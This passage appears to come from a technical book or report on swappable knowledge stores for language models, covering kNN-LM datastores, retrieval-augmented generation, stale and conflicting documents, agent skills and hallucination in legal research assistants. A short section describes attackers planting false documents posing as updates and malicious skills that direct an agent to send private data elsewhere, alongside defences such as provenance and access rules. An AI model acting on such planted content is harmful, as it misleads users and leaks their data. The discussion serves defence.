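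They trained a model of 1.3 billion weights only on public-domain text and permissively licensed software. They put riskier text, such as news, copyrighted books, private emails and medical notes, into datastores of up to a billion entries, one for each kind of text. For comparison, they used Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on riskier text.

Over eight kinds of text, SILO's average perplexity was 19.0 without the datastores and 12.0 with them, compared with 11.3 for Pythia. The datastores thus closed about 90% of the gap to Pythia, but their benefit varied widely by kind of text. On medical notes, the datastore lowered SILO's perplexity from 19.0 to 6.6, far better than Pythia's 13.1. On books, perplexity fell only from 19.3 to 17.4, compared with Pythia's 12.6. The researchers also attached the right datastore for each test, an advantage that a deployed assistant might lack.

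Substituting Pythia for each part of the system in turn showed where the remaining gap came from. Using Pythia to compute the keys helped only a little, but using it to make the model's own prediction helped much more. Most of the weakness was in the model, which had never learned from such text, and the datastore could only partly make up for it.

A developer is more likely to be asked to remove one author's work than to disconnect a whole datastore. Min and colleagues tested SILO on each of the seven Harry Potter books in turn, with the other six either in the datastore or deleted from it. Average perplexity was 12.9 with the other six and 16.5 without them. With no datastore it was 17.4, so deleting six books removed about 80% of the benefit. Another stored document might still quote the books, but the deleted entries can't affect any later prediction. Methods that try to remove the effect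 of particular texts from trained weights don't guarantee that those texts will stop affecting predictions.

The store also makes part of each prediction traceable. In one of SILO's examples, the test text from the sixth novel mentions a mass breakout, and the next word is "Azkaban", the wizards' prison. The nearest neighbour is a passage in the fourth novel about a character who was sent there without trial. The researchers selected these examples and did not report how often the top neighbour was a sensible source.

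In an example from Khandelwal and colleagues, the text ends with "Bizet's" and the next word is "Carmen". The store gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.624, more than half of it from a single sentence about operas that Mahler staged, and the model alone gave it 0.167. If λ, the store's weight, is 0.25, the final probability is 0.281, of which the store contributed 0.156. An engineer can list the entries behind that 0.156 and how much each one added. Unlike an ordinary citation, this list records what caused that part of the prediction. The other 0.125 came from the model's weights and has no identifiable source. Each list also covers only one token, so a sentence of twenty tokens may have twenty different main sources.

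Min and colleagues caution that SILO may not remove all legal risk. It can still copy stored text word for word, and a developer may still need permission to store that text.

### Better recall, but no better reasoning

These experiments mostly measured how well models predict text. Geng, Zhao and Rush asked whether a datastore also helps a model answer questions. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, on 22 datasets. They used two datastores, one with 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and one with 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks.

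The stores generally helped on tasks that a model can do by matching patterns, such as deciding whether a review is positive. Llama 3's score rose from 64.3% to 71.4% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from 70.8% to 61.4% on a second test of the same kind. Some gains had little to do with retrieving relevant text. The mathematics textbooks raised Llama 2's score on one set of film reviews from 79.7% to 82.6%, and when Geng and colleagues examined one such success, they judged it a coincidence.

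On reasoning tasks, the model usually did better without a datastore. Llama 2 solved 14.8% of a set of school mathematics problems by itself, 13.5% with the textbooks and 12.1% with the general datastore. On questions written from Wikipedia articles, its score fell from 23.2 to 22.5 with the datastore that contained Wikipedia text. Many of the differences were under a point, so the results are stronger evidence that datastores fail to help reasoning than that they harm it.

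The researchers then made retrieval perfect by putting the test questions and their answers into the store. Llama 3's score on a multiple-choice science test rose from 55.8 to 95.6. On two sets of open questions, its score rose from 23.6 to 46.4 and from 25.1 to 49.9, so it still lost about half the marks even though the answer was among the neighbours. Better search would therefore help a great deal but would not be enough.

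Two examples suggest why. One question lists three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, and asks how many instruments there are. The model alone correctly answered 11. With the datastore it answered 10, because the neighbours were sentences like one containing "total completion time of" 10, which resembled the question only in that a number came next. Another question asked for an actor who had appeared in two television series. The neighbours were all about one of the series, and the model named the wrong member of its cast. The method adds probability to single tokens and has no step that combines two entries.

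For the same reason, a kNN-LM would probably fail the consequence test. Changing the value "5" to "7" in one entry does not change any calculated doses elsewhere in the store. Even the direct correction takes some work, because a handbook that states the dose in ten places produces ten entries. Engineers also have to recompute the keys for the words after each "5", since those keys were computed from text that included the old figure.

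The store can also fail to retrieve rare words. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) used a datastore of 117 million tokens to test Khandelwal and colleagues' suggestion that the store is particularly helpful for rare patterns such as names and facts. When the correct token occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the store, the neighbours on average gave it a lower probability than the model did alone, so mixing them in made the prediction worse. Most of the rare tokens were not among the neighbours at all. This is discouraging for a drug handbook, where many important words are rare.

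### Keys that only one model can use

Moving a kNN-LM to a new subject area takes one run of the model over the new text. It is harder to switch to a different model, because the datastore's keys are the original model's hidden states. The three models that Geng and colleagues tested all have hidden states of 4,096 numbers, but training gave those numbers a different meaning in each model. Searching one model's keys with another model's hidden state would return irrelevant entries, so the researchers had to build each datastore three times, once for each model.

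An engineer who changes the model still has the text, and can rebuild the store by running the new model over the whole collection. The engineer can instead keep the old model only to compute keys and let the new one make its own predictions, as Min and colleagues did when they combined SILO with Pythia. Every prediction then requires both models, and they must divide text into the same tokens.

Any store searched by comparing lists of numbers depends in this way on the model that made the lists. The dependence is milder in retrieval-augmented generation. Changing the embedding model requires recomputing every embedding, but the language model can be replaced freely because it receives the passages as text.

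### From a datastore to a trained network

The stores were also very large. WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, is about half a gigabyte of text, but its datastore takes up nearly 500 gigabytes even with the smallest GPT-2 model. Some later designs kept a searchable store. In *Co-LMLM*, for example, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to copy facts from a knowledge base instead of memorising them. Other researchers replaced the search with a network that imitates it.

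Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, built an ordinary datastore and recorded the *p_kNN* values it gave for the training text. They then trained a separate network to produce the same probabilities directly from the model's hidden state, and mixed its output with the model's prediction using the same formula as before. A datastore for 5 billion tokens would take up 40 terabytes, while the network takes up 4 gigabytes. Over five sets of questions, Mistral averaged 32.1 alone, 32.6 with kNN-LM, 33.4 with retrieval-augmented generation and 36.1 with the network. The network also produced its first token 5.6 times sooner than kNN-LM.

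The network does not keep the datastore's separate entries, so nobody can read its contents, list the passages behind a prediction, or delete a book without retraining it. Zhoubian and colleagues class the kNN-LM datastore as explicit memory because it is a stable collection with its own search mechanism, and the network has neither. Engineers can still attach, remove or exchange the network as a whole. It is still tied to one model because its input is that model's hidden state, and the researchers trained separate networks for Llama 2 and Mistral.

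In *Memory Decoder*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced that dependence by training a small language model that processes the text independently. It works with any model that divides text into the same tokens, and a single memory of this kind improved predictions for Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights.

Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, scaled the method to a datastore of 207 billion tokens. They also trained swappable memories for biology, law and finance, which raised the average score of each of five Qwen models by more than 9 points. Moving these memories to models with a different set of tokens took further training, at 20% of the original budget, and gave smaller gains of 4.3 and 7.8 points.

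The same researchers tested how often the biology memory could reproduce its training text. Given the start of a training example, it reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7% of cases, compared with 42.4% for a model trained on the same text in the usual way. They describe this as stronger traceability to the training data. It would be a drawback for SILO's purposes, because the memory can repeat a protected text word for word but has no entry that the text's owner could ask the developer to delete.

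## Retrieval-augmented generation: replacing the document index

A kNN-LM's datastore works only with the model that computed its keys, and kNN-LM has no step that combines two entries. Retrieval-augmented generation avoids both problems because it keeps documents as ordinary text and gives the model whole passages to read. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and tested whether they could replace the documents without retraining the model.

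### From documents to an answer

Lewis and colleagues took a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and cut every article into passages of 100 words, about 21 million in all. One small network, the document encoder, computed an embedding for each passage, and another, the query encoder, computed an embedding for each question. The passage embeddings went into an *index*, a structure that let the search program find the best five or ten matches without comparing the question with all 21 million passages. The generator, a language model called BART with 400 million weights, then read the question together with a passage and wrote an answer.

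BART read each passage separately, so the system had to combine several sets of predictions. It gave more weight to passages that matched the question better:

*p(answer) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) · p(answer | question, passage)*

Suppose a search for the gentamicin dose gives Hospital B's handbook page a probability of 0.7 and an old ward leaflet 0.3. The generator gives "7" a probability of 0.9 after reading the handbook page and 0.1 after reading the leaflet. The total probability of "7" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Unlike the kNN-LM formula, this one has no separate term for the model's own prediction, but the generator's weights still affect every term because they determine how it interprets each passage. The standard version today puts all the passages into one context window, so the model can take a dose from one and a maximum from another.

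The researchers trained the query encoder and the generator on pairs of questions and answers, but kept the document encoder fixed. Changing it would have meant repeatedly recomputing the passage embeddings during training. Keeping it fixed also made the store easier to replace, since engineers can run new documents through the same encoder and load the result.

Some knowledge stayed in the generator. On one standard set of questions, the system was right 11.8% of the time even when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. When it wrote about Hemingway's novels, a retrieved passage strongly influenced the first word of the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but after that the passages made little difference, and BART could finish the title without them. A sentence with a good source may therefore still come partly from the generator's weights.

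### Swapping one year's Wikipedia for another's

For their swap test, Lewis and colleagues built a second index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia. They listed 82 world leaders whose positions had changed hands between the dates of the two indexes, then asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index.

| | Leaders in 2016 | Leaders in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
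| 2016 index | 70% correct | 4% correct |
| 2018 index | 12% correct | 68% correct |

The answers changed with the index. If they had come from the weights, the two rows would look alike. The 12% may come from 2018 articles that still mentioned the previous office-holder. Even with the right index, the system missed about three leaders in ten, and the test covered only one kind of fact from one encyclopedia. Swapping the index was also a smaller change than replacing a medical rule base with one about car horns.

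*Atlas* (2022) describes a similar test with Wikipedia indexes from 2017 and 2020 and a model with 11 billion weights. The researchers trained the model on 248 questions with their 2017 answers. When they replaced the 2017 index with the 2020 one, the model got 53.1% of the 2020 answers right, close to its score for 2017. The swap also worked in reverse. A model trained on 2020 answers but given the 2017 index got 50.1% of the 2017 answers right and only 4.2% of the 2020 ones.

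For comparison, they trained T5, a model of the same size with no index, on the same 2020 answers. It scored 4.8% for 2017 and 3.6% for 2020. T5's weights evidently held few of these facts, so a model like this has little memorised knowledge that could conflict with an index. Both experiments are now of historical interest, mainly because current models have memorised far more, but also because they search differently.

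### Training on the same facts instead

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, compared retrieval and training as ways to update a model with facts that changed between January 2024 and October 2025, such as who was the richest person in the world. They used a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, whose training data ended in December 2023. They either fine-tuned it on the new facts or put the facts in a store for it to search.

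| Method | Events before 2024 | One new fact | Several new facts about one subject | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0% | 11.3% | 1.4% | 45.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 35.1% | 71.2% | 4.1% | 40.3% |
| Retrieval | 10.8% | 80.3% | 39.9% | 45.4% |

Fine-tuning taught the model most of the single facts, but the model could hardly combine them and lost some of what it had known before. Retrieval did better on the new facts and did not affect general knowledge. In the first column, retrieval unexpectedly did much more harm than fine-tuning, because the store contained nothing from before 2024. A search for the richest person in March 2014 could only return people who held that position ten years later. GPT-4o had the same problem, and its score fell from 61.3% to 9.9%.

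The weights had not changed, so the old knowledge was still there. The researchers recovered it by having the model list the relevant earlier events from memory, then placing those on a timeline with the retrieved ones. With this method, GPT-4o scored 64.0% on the older events, compared with 6.3% without the recall step. Anyone who replaces a store should therefore also test questions that the new store doesn't cover.

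### Models that run their own searches

The systems of 2020 and 2022 searched once, using the question as the query, before the generator wrote anything. In 2026 the model often runs the search. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes *agents*, which are models that act through tools such as search engines. These agents decide during their reasoning when to search, what to search for and how, and they can read the results and search again. Some developers now also adapt the search program to agents. The one in *Agentic-R* (2026) learns from queries that an agent wrote.

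Repeated searching helps with complicated questions. In experiments by Liu, Cao and Li, it raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4% to 45.8% on questions that needed facts about several subjects. But a model that controls when it searches can skip the search and answer from its weights.

Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026), in *BlindToChange*, measured how often this happens. They collected deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, which were too recent for the eight models they tested to have learned about in training. For the death of the computer scientist Tony Hoare in March, they used a direct question, whether Hoare was alive, and an indirect one, a request for a few veteran British computer scientists to invite to write a foreword to a book on programming languages. They kept an indirect question only if the model, with search turned off, recommended the person in all three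 of its answers. If the model then left the person out with search turned on, that was good evidence it had found the news.

The models got at least 96.5% of the deaths right in nearly every set-up when they were asked directly and set to reason at length. On the indirect questions, with each company's own search tool, accuracy was typically 27.5 points lower, and with less reasoning the gap was 40.5 points. The gaps were smaller for people who had left office, at 15.0 and 18.7 points, perhaps because models more readily check whether someone still has a job than whether they are still alive.

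The models usually failed because they didn't search for what had changed, and rarely because they searched poorly. The researchers also ran all the models with one shared search tool, so that they could read every query, and told the models to search before answering anything that might have changed. In 13 of 15 set-ups, at least three-quarters of the failures on questions involving a death came from models that never searched for anything that could have revealed it. With little reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 did not search for 68% of these questions, but when it searched at least twice, it was right 79% of the time. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 35.5% to 94.5%, mostly because it searched more.

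*STALE* (2026) found a similar gap in agents that store their own memories. They could identify an outdated memory when asked about it, but went along with requests that presupposed it was still true. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall.

A doctor at the hospital might ask the assistant to draft a treatment plan and not mention gentamicin. If the model adds the drug itself without looking up the dose, the plan may contain the figure from its training, even if the pharmacy maintains the handbook carefully. The Shanghai prescription checker is safer in this respect because its software looks up every drug on the prescription, whether or not the model would have done so.

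### When a document contradicts the weights

Even when the right passage is in the context window, the model may not follow it. Early experiments disagreed about how often this happens. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that when Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, models kept to their trained answer about 47% of the time. It also reports that when Xie and colleagues later used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata argues that a passage with only the name changed is less convincing because its other details still fit the original.

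In a newer test, Jeripity Venkata first asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, without giving them a document. The models then saw a sentence that gave a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film. In one version, the sentence came before the question. In another, the conversation also included the model's own earlier answer. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows the share of cases in which each model adopted the wrong answer.

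| Model | Sentence before the question | After its own answer, obscure subject | After its own answer, well-known subject | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

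The first column shows that most models accepted a contradiction almost every time, which is good news for anyone who maintains a store. They accepted contradictions less often when they had already given an answer, especially about well-known subjects. This could matter in a long conversation, where an assistant might give the old dose from memory and only later retrieve the new one. Instructions made the largest difference. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it in essentially every case.

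That last result may be too optimistic for real documents, since each test document was a single blunt sentence. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) used whole passages and had the models explain their reasoning before choosing one of four answers. It also told the models to rely only on the passage. GPT-5.2 still scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted the model's weights than when the two agreed. Some of these contradictions were absurd, such as a passage that attributed the grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party. A change from 5 to 7 mg/kg is much easier to believe, so the 31-point gap probably overstates the risk for an ordinary correction.

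Telling GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge was no more reliable. In a test by Sun and colleagues, it answered 89.2% of questions correctly when the passage agreed with that knowledge and 33.7% when a plausible passage disagreed. An instruction changes how much a model relies on the document store and how much on its weights, but developers can't count on it to exclude either one.

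The kind of fact also matters. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context was least likely to change models' answers about facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that these traits predicted whether an answer would change better than the fact's popularity did. This is a problem because facts that change are the main reason to have a replaceable store. Jeripity Venkata found instead that popularity mattered and that the number of edits to a subject's database entry made no difference. But that study tested facts such as who directed a film, which don't change, so both findings may well be right for the kind of fact each tested.

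If another model marks the answers, a conflict between the supplied text and what that model learned in training can also distort the test. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a passage recommended putting motor oil on a sore tooth. The model being tested repeated this, as its instructions required, and GPT-4o marked the answer as incorrect because the advice was harmful. A hospital that uses a model to check whether answers match its new handbook could therefore get false alarms wherever the handbook differs from the checking model's training.

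### When the passages are incomplete

A passage can also be correct and relevant but leave out something the answer needs. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if a reader could build a plausible answer from it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a system can apply it before anyone knows the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether context was sufficient with 93% accuracy, measured against human labels on 115 difficult examples.

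When the context is insufficient, a model should ideally say that it doesn't know. Models from 2024 often gave a wrong answer instead, and retrieval made them less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Abstentions fell partly because the retrieved passages let the models answer more questions correctly, but wrong answers also replaced some abstentions. The researchers suggest that any text in the context may make a model more confident, even if it doesn't contain the answer.

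In the hospital, a search might return the passage with the 7 mg/kg dose but miss the next passage, which reduces the dose for patients with kidney disease. The assistant could then recommend too high a dose for one of these patients and cite a real page from the current handbook. Cutting documents into short passages makes this error more likely.

Refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient would be safe but would lose many correct answers, because the larger models still got 35% to 62% of such questions right. Those answers came from the weights, partial clues or lucky guesses. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its own confidence, and had the system abstain below a chosen threshold. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10%. A hospital could set the threshold high and accept more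 abstentions. It might also prefer to forbid answers from the weights altogether, even if that meant losing some correct ones.

### What editing a document corrects

After the pharmacy corrects a dose in the handbook, answers that draw on that page should use the new figure. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) found that four open models followed an up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials.

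They also found that models follow outdated documents too often, which is a problem if the old dose remains in a leaflet that nobody edited. Their test set has 317 cases in which official advice or rules changed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. In one, the US Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old doctrine that courts should defer to government agencies. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly by itself and added one outdated document. With no instruction to trust it, the document overturned 30% of the correct answers from a Llama model and 37% from a Qwen model. When the models were told to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right.

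So the instruction that makes a model obey a corrected page also makes it obey a forgotten copy of the old one.

Often the search returns both the old and the new value. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 100 questions about facts in an agent's memory, which held both an old and a new value in 74 cases. With the whole memory in the context window, the model answered 11 of those 74 correctly and all 26 of the others. Retrieving only a small amount of text raised the 11 to 19, although both values were still present. The comparison makes the store look somewhat worse than it is, because the new values in the 74 cases were invented and the model could already answer 19 of the other 26 from its weights. Still, adding the new value without removing the old one was clearly not enough for the model to answer reliably.

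Ahmed and colleagues found that putting dates on documents did little to help models work out which one applied. They tested 50 changes whose exact dates they could confirm. For each change, they showed the model the same old document twice and altered only the date on which the question was supposedly asked, so that the document was valid the first time and out of date the second. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model switched in 47 cases when the prompt gave the end date in a sentence and in all 50 when it used a small table. Smaller models improved less.

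A pharmacy that has to keep old pages for its records should therefore mark each one with the day it expired. Ranking recent documents higher in the search also helped, but less, reducing overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. Wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top.

Stored results are another kind of copy. To save time, a system may keep answers to common questions or preprocess its documents into a form the model can load quickly. Editing the handbook changes neither, so the software has to record which results came from which page and discard or rebuild them when that page changes. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) found that, when many updates had accumulated, the best of the methods tested was to search for the relevant update and place it in the context window as text.

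Correcting a page in the index leaves the old figure in the model's weights. The model can still give that figure when it doesn't search or when the search misses the corrected page. Even an answer that cites the corrected page may come from the weights, because a model can cite a page it did not use.

### Whoever can write to the store can change the answers

Jeripity Venkata points out that models' readiness to follow documents makes them easy to mislead as well as easy to correct. An outsider can mislead a system by getting a false document into the store, without access to the model. Ahmed and colleagues' outdated documents were all genuine when written, but other researchers study documents planted by attackers. *PURPOSE* (2026), for example, is about attacks that pose as updates and exploit how a system settles conflicts between its sources. A system that always prefers the newest document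 would be an obvious target.

The main defences are ordinary record-keeping. *Provenance* is a record of where each document came from, which lets the software prioritise the pharmacy's own pages over an unsigned leaflet. Access rules limit who can add or edit documents. A version history records every change, so staff can find out when a wrong dose appeared, who entered it and which answers it may have affected, and then restore the earlier text. These measures don't prevent the pharmacy's own mistakes, but the version history makes them easier to undo. The operator of an agent that searches the open web has little control over access rules or version history, and so must rely almost entirely on provenance.

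### Instruction files that agents load when needed

The stores described so far mostly hold facts. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic introduced Agent Skills, which put procedures in the replaceable store as well. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md, and possibly other documents and small programs. When the agent starts, its context window contains only the name and a short description of each skill, so even a large collection takes up little room. If a description seems to fit the task, the agent opens the full file, and from there it can open any further files it needs.

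Anthropic's example is a skill for PDF documents. Its main file refers to a second file about filling in forms, which the agent reads only if it has a form to fill in. The folder also contains a program that lists a form's fields. The agent can run the program without reading its code, and the program works the same way every time, whereas a language model listing the fields itself might not.

Selecting a skill is a kind of retrieval in which the model chooses from a list of descriptions instead of comparing embeddings. This selection can presumably fail in the way Phukan and colleagues observed, if the model does not detect a need to look. Anthropic's article gives no figures for how often Claude picks the right skill.

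Hospital A might write a skill for checking prescriptions in a set order, with allergies first, then kidney function, then the dose. Clancey complained that in MYCIN this kind of plan was implicit in the order of the rules. In a skill, the plan is written out in plain language, and Hospital B can replace it along with the doses. Anthropic published the skill format as an open standard in December 2025, so in principle skills can be used with other companies' software. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* says that people can keep skills in Git, a program that records every version of a file, and that product managers and other non-engineers already write them.

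A store that contains procedures and programs needs more protection than one that contains only facts, because a malicious skill can direct an agent to send private data elsewhere or take other harmful actions, as well as cause the wrong answers that a false document can. Anthropic advises installing skills only from trusted sources and auditing any others before use, especially their code and any instructions to connect to outside networks.

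A skill's programs can also contain facts, such as the obesity threshold in the dose calculator. If one of these programs contains the 450 mg maximum, the assistant will keep applying that limit after the pharmacy changes the handbook, and may never read the line of code that contains it.

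## Legal research tools: checking answers against a cited database

Lawyers have to show a court where each statement of law comes from, so an assistant that cites its sources should suit them. In late 2023, the two dominant American legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, began selling assistants that combine a language model with their own databases. The assistant retrieves documents such as cases and statutes, writes an answer, and puts citations beside its claims for the lawyer to open and read. Language models can make up false information, called hallucinations. A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations".

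### The Stanford study

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these promises in the spring of 2024. They put 202 questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and to Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The Westlaw tool searches cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers. For comparison, they also asked GPT-4 with no database.

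Eighty of the questions were about general points of law, some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned rules that differed between courts or had recently changed, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels. The researchers registered the questions in advance so that nobody could accuse them of picking ones the tools got wrong. They marked the answers by hand.

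An answer counted as hallucinated if it was false, or if it was true but *misgrounded*, meaning that the cited source did not support it. The researchers give the example of an answer that correctly states the constitutional right to same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. An answer counted as incomplete if the tool refused to respond or gave no citation for its main claims.

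| Assistant | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate looks as low as Lexis+ AI's only because it left most questions without a complete answer. Among complete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinated, compared with roughly 45% each for Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw, both Thomson Reuters products. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

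GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. The Westlaw assistant appears to have run on GPT-4 too, so comparing the two is close to testing the same model with and without the database. The comparison suggests that the database prevented some errors but far from all of them. It is a rough test because the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to give wrong answers where it would otherwise have declined to answer.

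### A real citation for an overturned rule

Until 2022, American courts judged many restrictions on abortion by whether they placed an "undue burden" on access to it. That standard came from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overturned in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Courts now ask only whether a restriction has a rational basis, which is much easier for a state to show.

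Two years after *Dobbs* overturned *Casey*'s undue burden standard, Lexis+ AI still gave it as current law. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that describes the standard and that no court had overturned. A lawyer who checked only that the cited case existed and was still valid would have found nothing wrong.

Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake with better sources. The preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) reports that the tool cited three articles that all discuss the reversal of *Casey*, including one with "After the Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

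The researchers compared the answers with the retrieved documents to find the causes of the errors. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the retrieved documents looked relevant. A better database would not have prevented one such error, in which the assistant wrote that a court had recognised players' property rights in the online game Second Life, when the passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant.

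### The dispute over which product to test

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. In a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research into cases and statutes, and that the Westlaw assistant was the right tool for that. The Stanford group replied that the company had denied its repeated requests for access to the Westlaw assistant. But LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) fairly criticized the researchers for quoting the "nearly zero" promise, which was about the Westlaw assistant, when they had tested Ask Practical Law AI.

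Thomson Reuters then gave them access to the Westlaw assistant, and they ran the questions through it in late May. It hallucinated about twice as often as the product the company had called unsuitable.

Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests showed an accuracy of about 90%. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements. The company suggested that the study included kinds of questions its customers rarely or never ask. That may well be right, since Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and do not present their figures as error rates for everyday use. But the response includes none of the questions or answers behind the 90%, so it is hard to say how much of the gap the choice of questions explains.

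LexisNexis had done best and publicized the result. Its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* also argues that the company never promised perfect answers, only that every linked citation would be free of hallucination. Magesh and colleagues consider that standard too weak, because a tool could meet it by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question.

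### Error rates since 2024

The 2024 figures describe products that both companies have since updated. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters's August 2025 CoCounsel release. There seems to be no comparable public test of either release, so nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence how often the leading products are wrong now.

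The nearest substitute is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which used 200 questions from law firms. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing whether they came from one of three smaller legal tools, from ChatGPT with web search, or from lawyers working without generative AI. The legal tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored 6 points higher for the quality of their cited sources. Access to a legal database seems to have improved the citations more than the answers. When ChatGPT could not find a particular law or judgment, it sometimes reported this and answered from its weights anyway, which could earn it partial marks. The lawyers scored below all four products on both measures.

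These results may overstate how well the industry's tools perform, because Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are all missing from the results.

Laboratory systems still make many errors. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) examined eight, each pairing one of two search programs with one of four language models, on questions about the European Union's data protection regulation and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers, depending on the system and the body of law, contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. On the data protection questions, the figure for GPT-5 was 20% with keyword search and 36% with embedding search. With keyword search, GPT-5 made about 18 claims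 per answer, so an error rate of only 1.5% per claim put errors in a fifth of its answers.

Errors also continue to reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker listing 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, including 1,264 from 2026. These counts don't measure an error rate, because lawyers and people representing themselves also use AI far more than they used to. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted copying legal claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

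### Does the source exist?

An auditor can ask whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model used it to produce the claim. Software can easily check whether the source exists by looking up the citation in the database. Lexis+ AI does this automatically, and if a citation appears without a link, the software could not validate it.

A cited source can exist and still not support the answer. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it gave a working citation to a real case in which someone else had written the opinion.

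### Does it support the claim?

In 933 of the tracker's 2,203 court matters, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it did not support. To catch this, a reader has to open the source and understand it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether a source supports a legal claim depends on factors such as jurisdiction, date and the stage of the proceedings, so a passage can match a claim word for word and still not justify it.

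In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024), writing as head of product management for Westlaw, considers a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer fairly harmless, because a researcher who reads the cited case will notice. The 933 court matters suggest that many people do not read the cited case. Dahn also concedes that even if only 1% of answers contained errors, lawyers would have to check every answer, which reduces the time such a tool can save.

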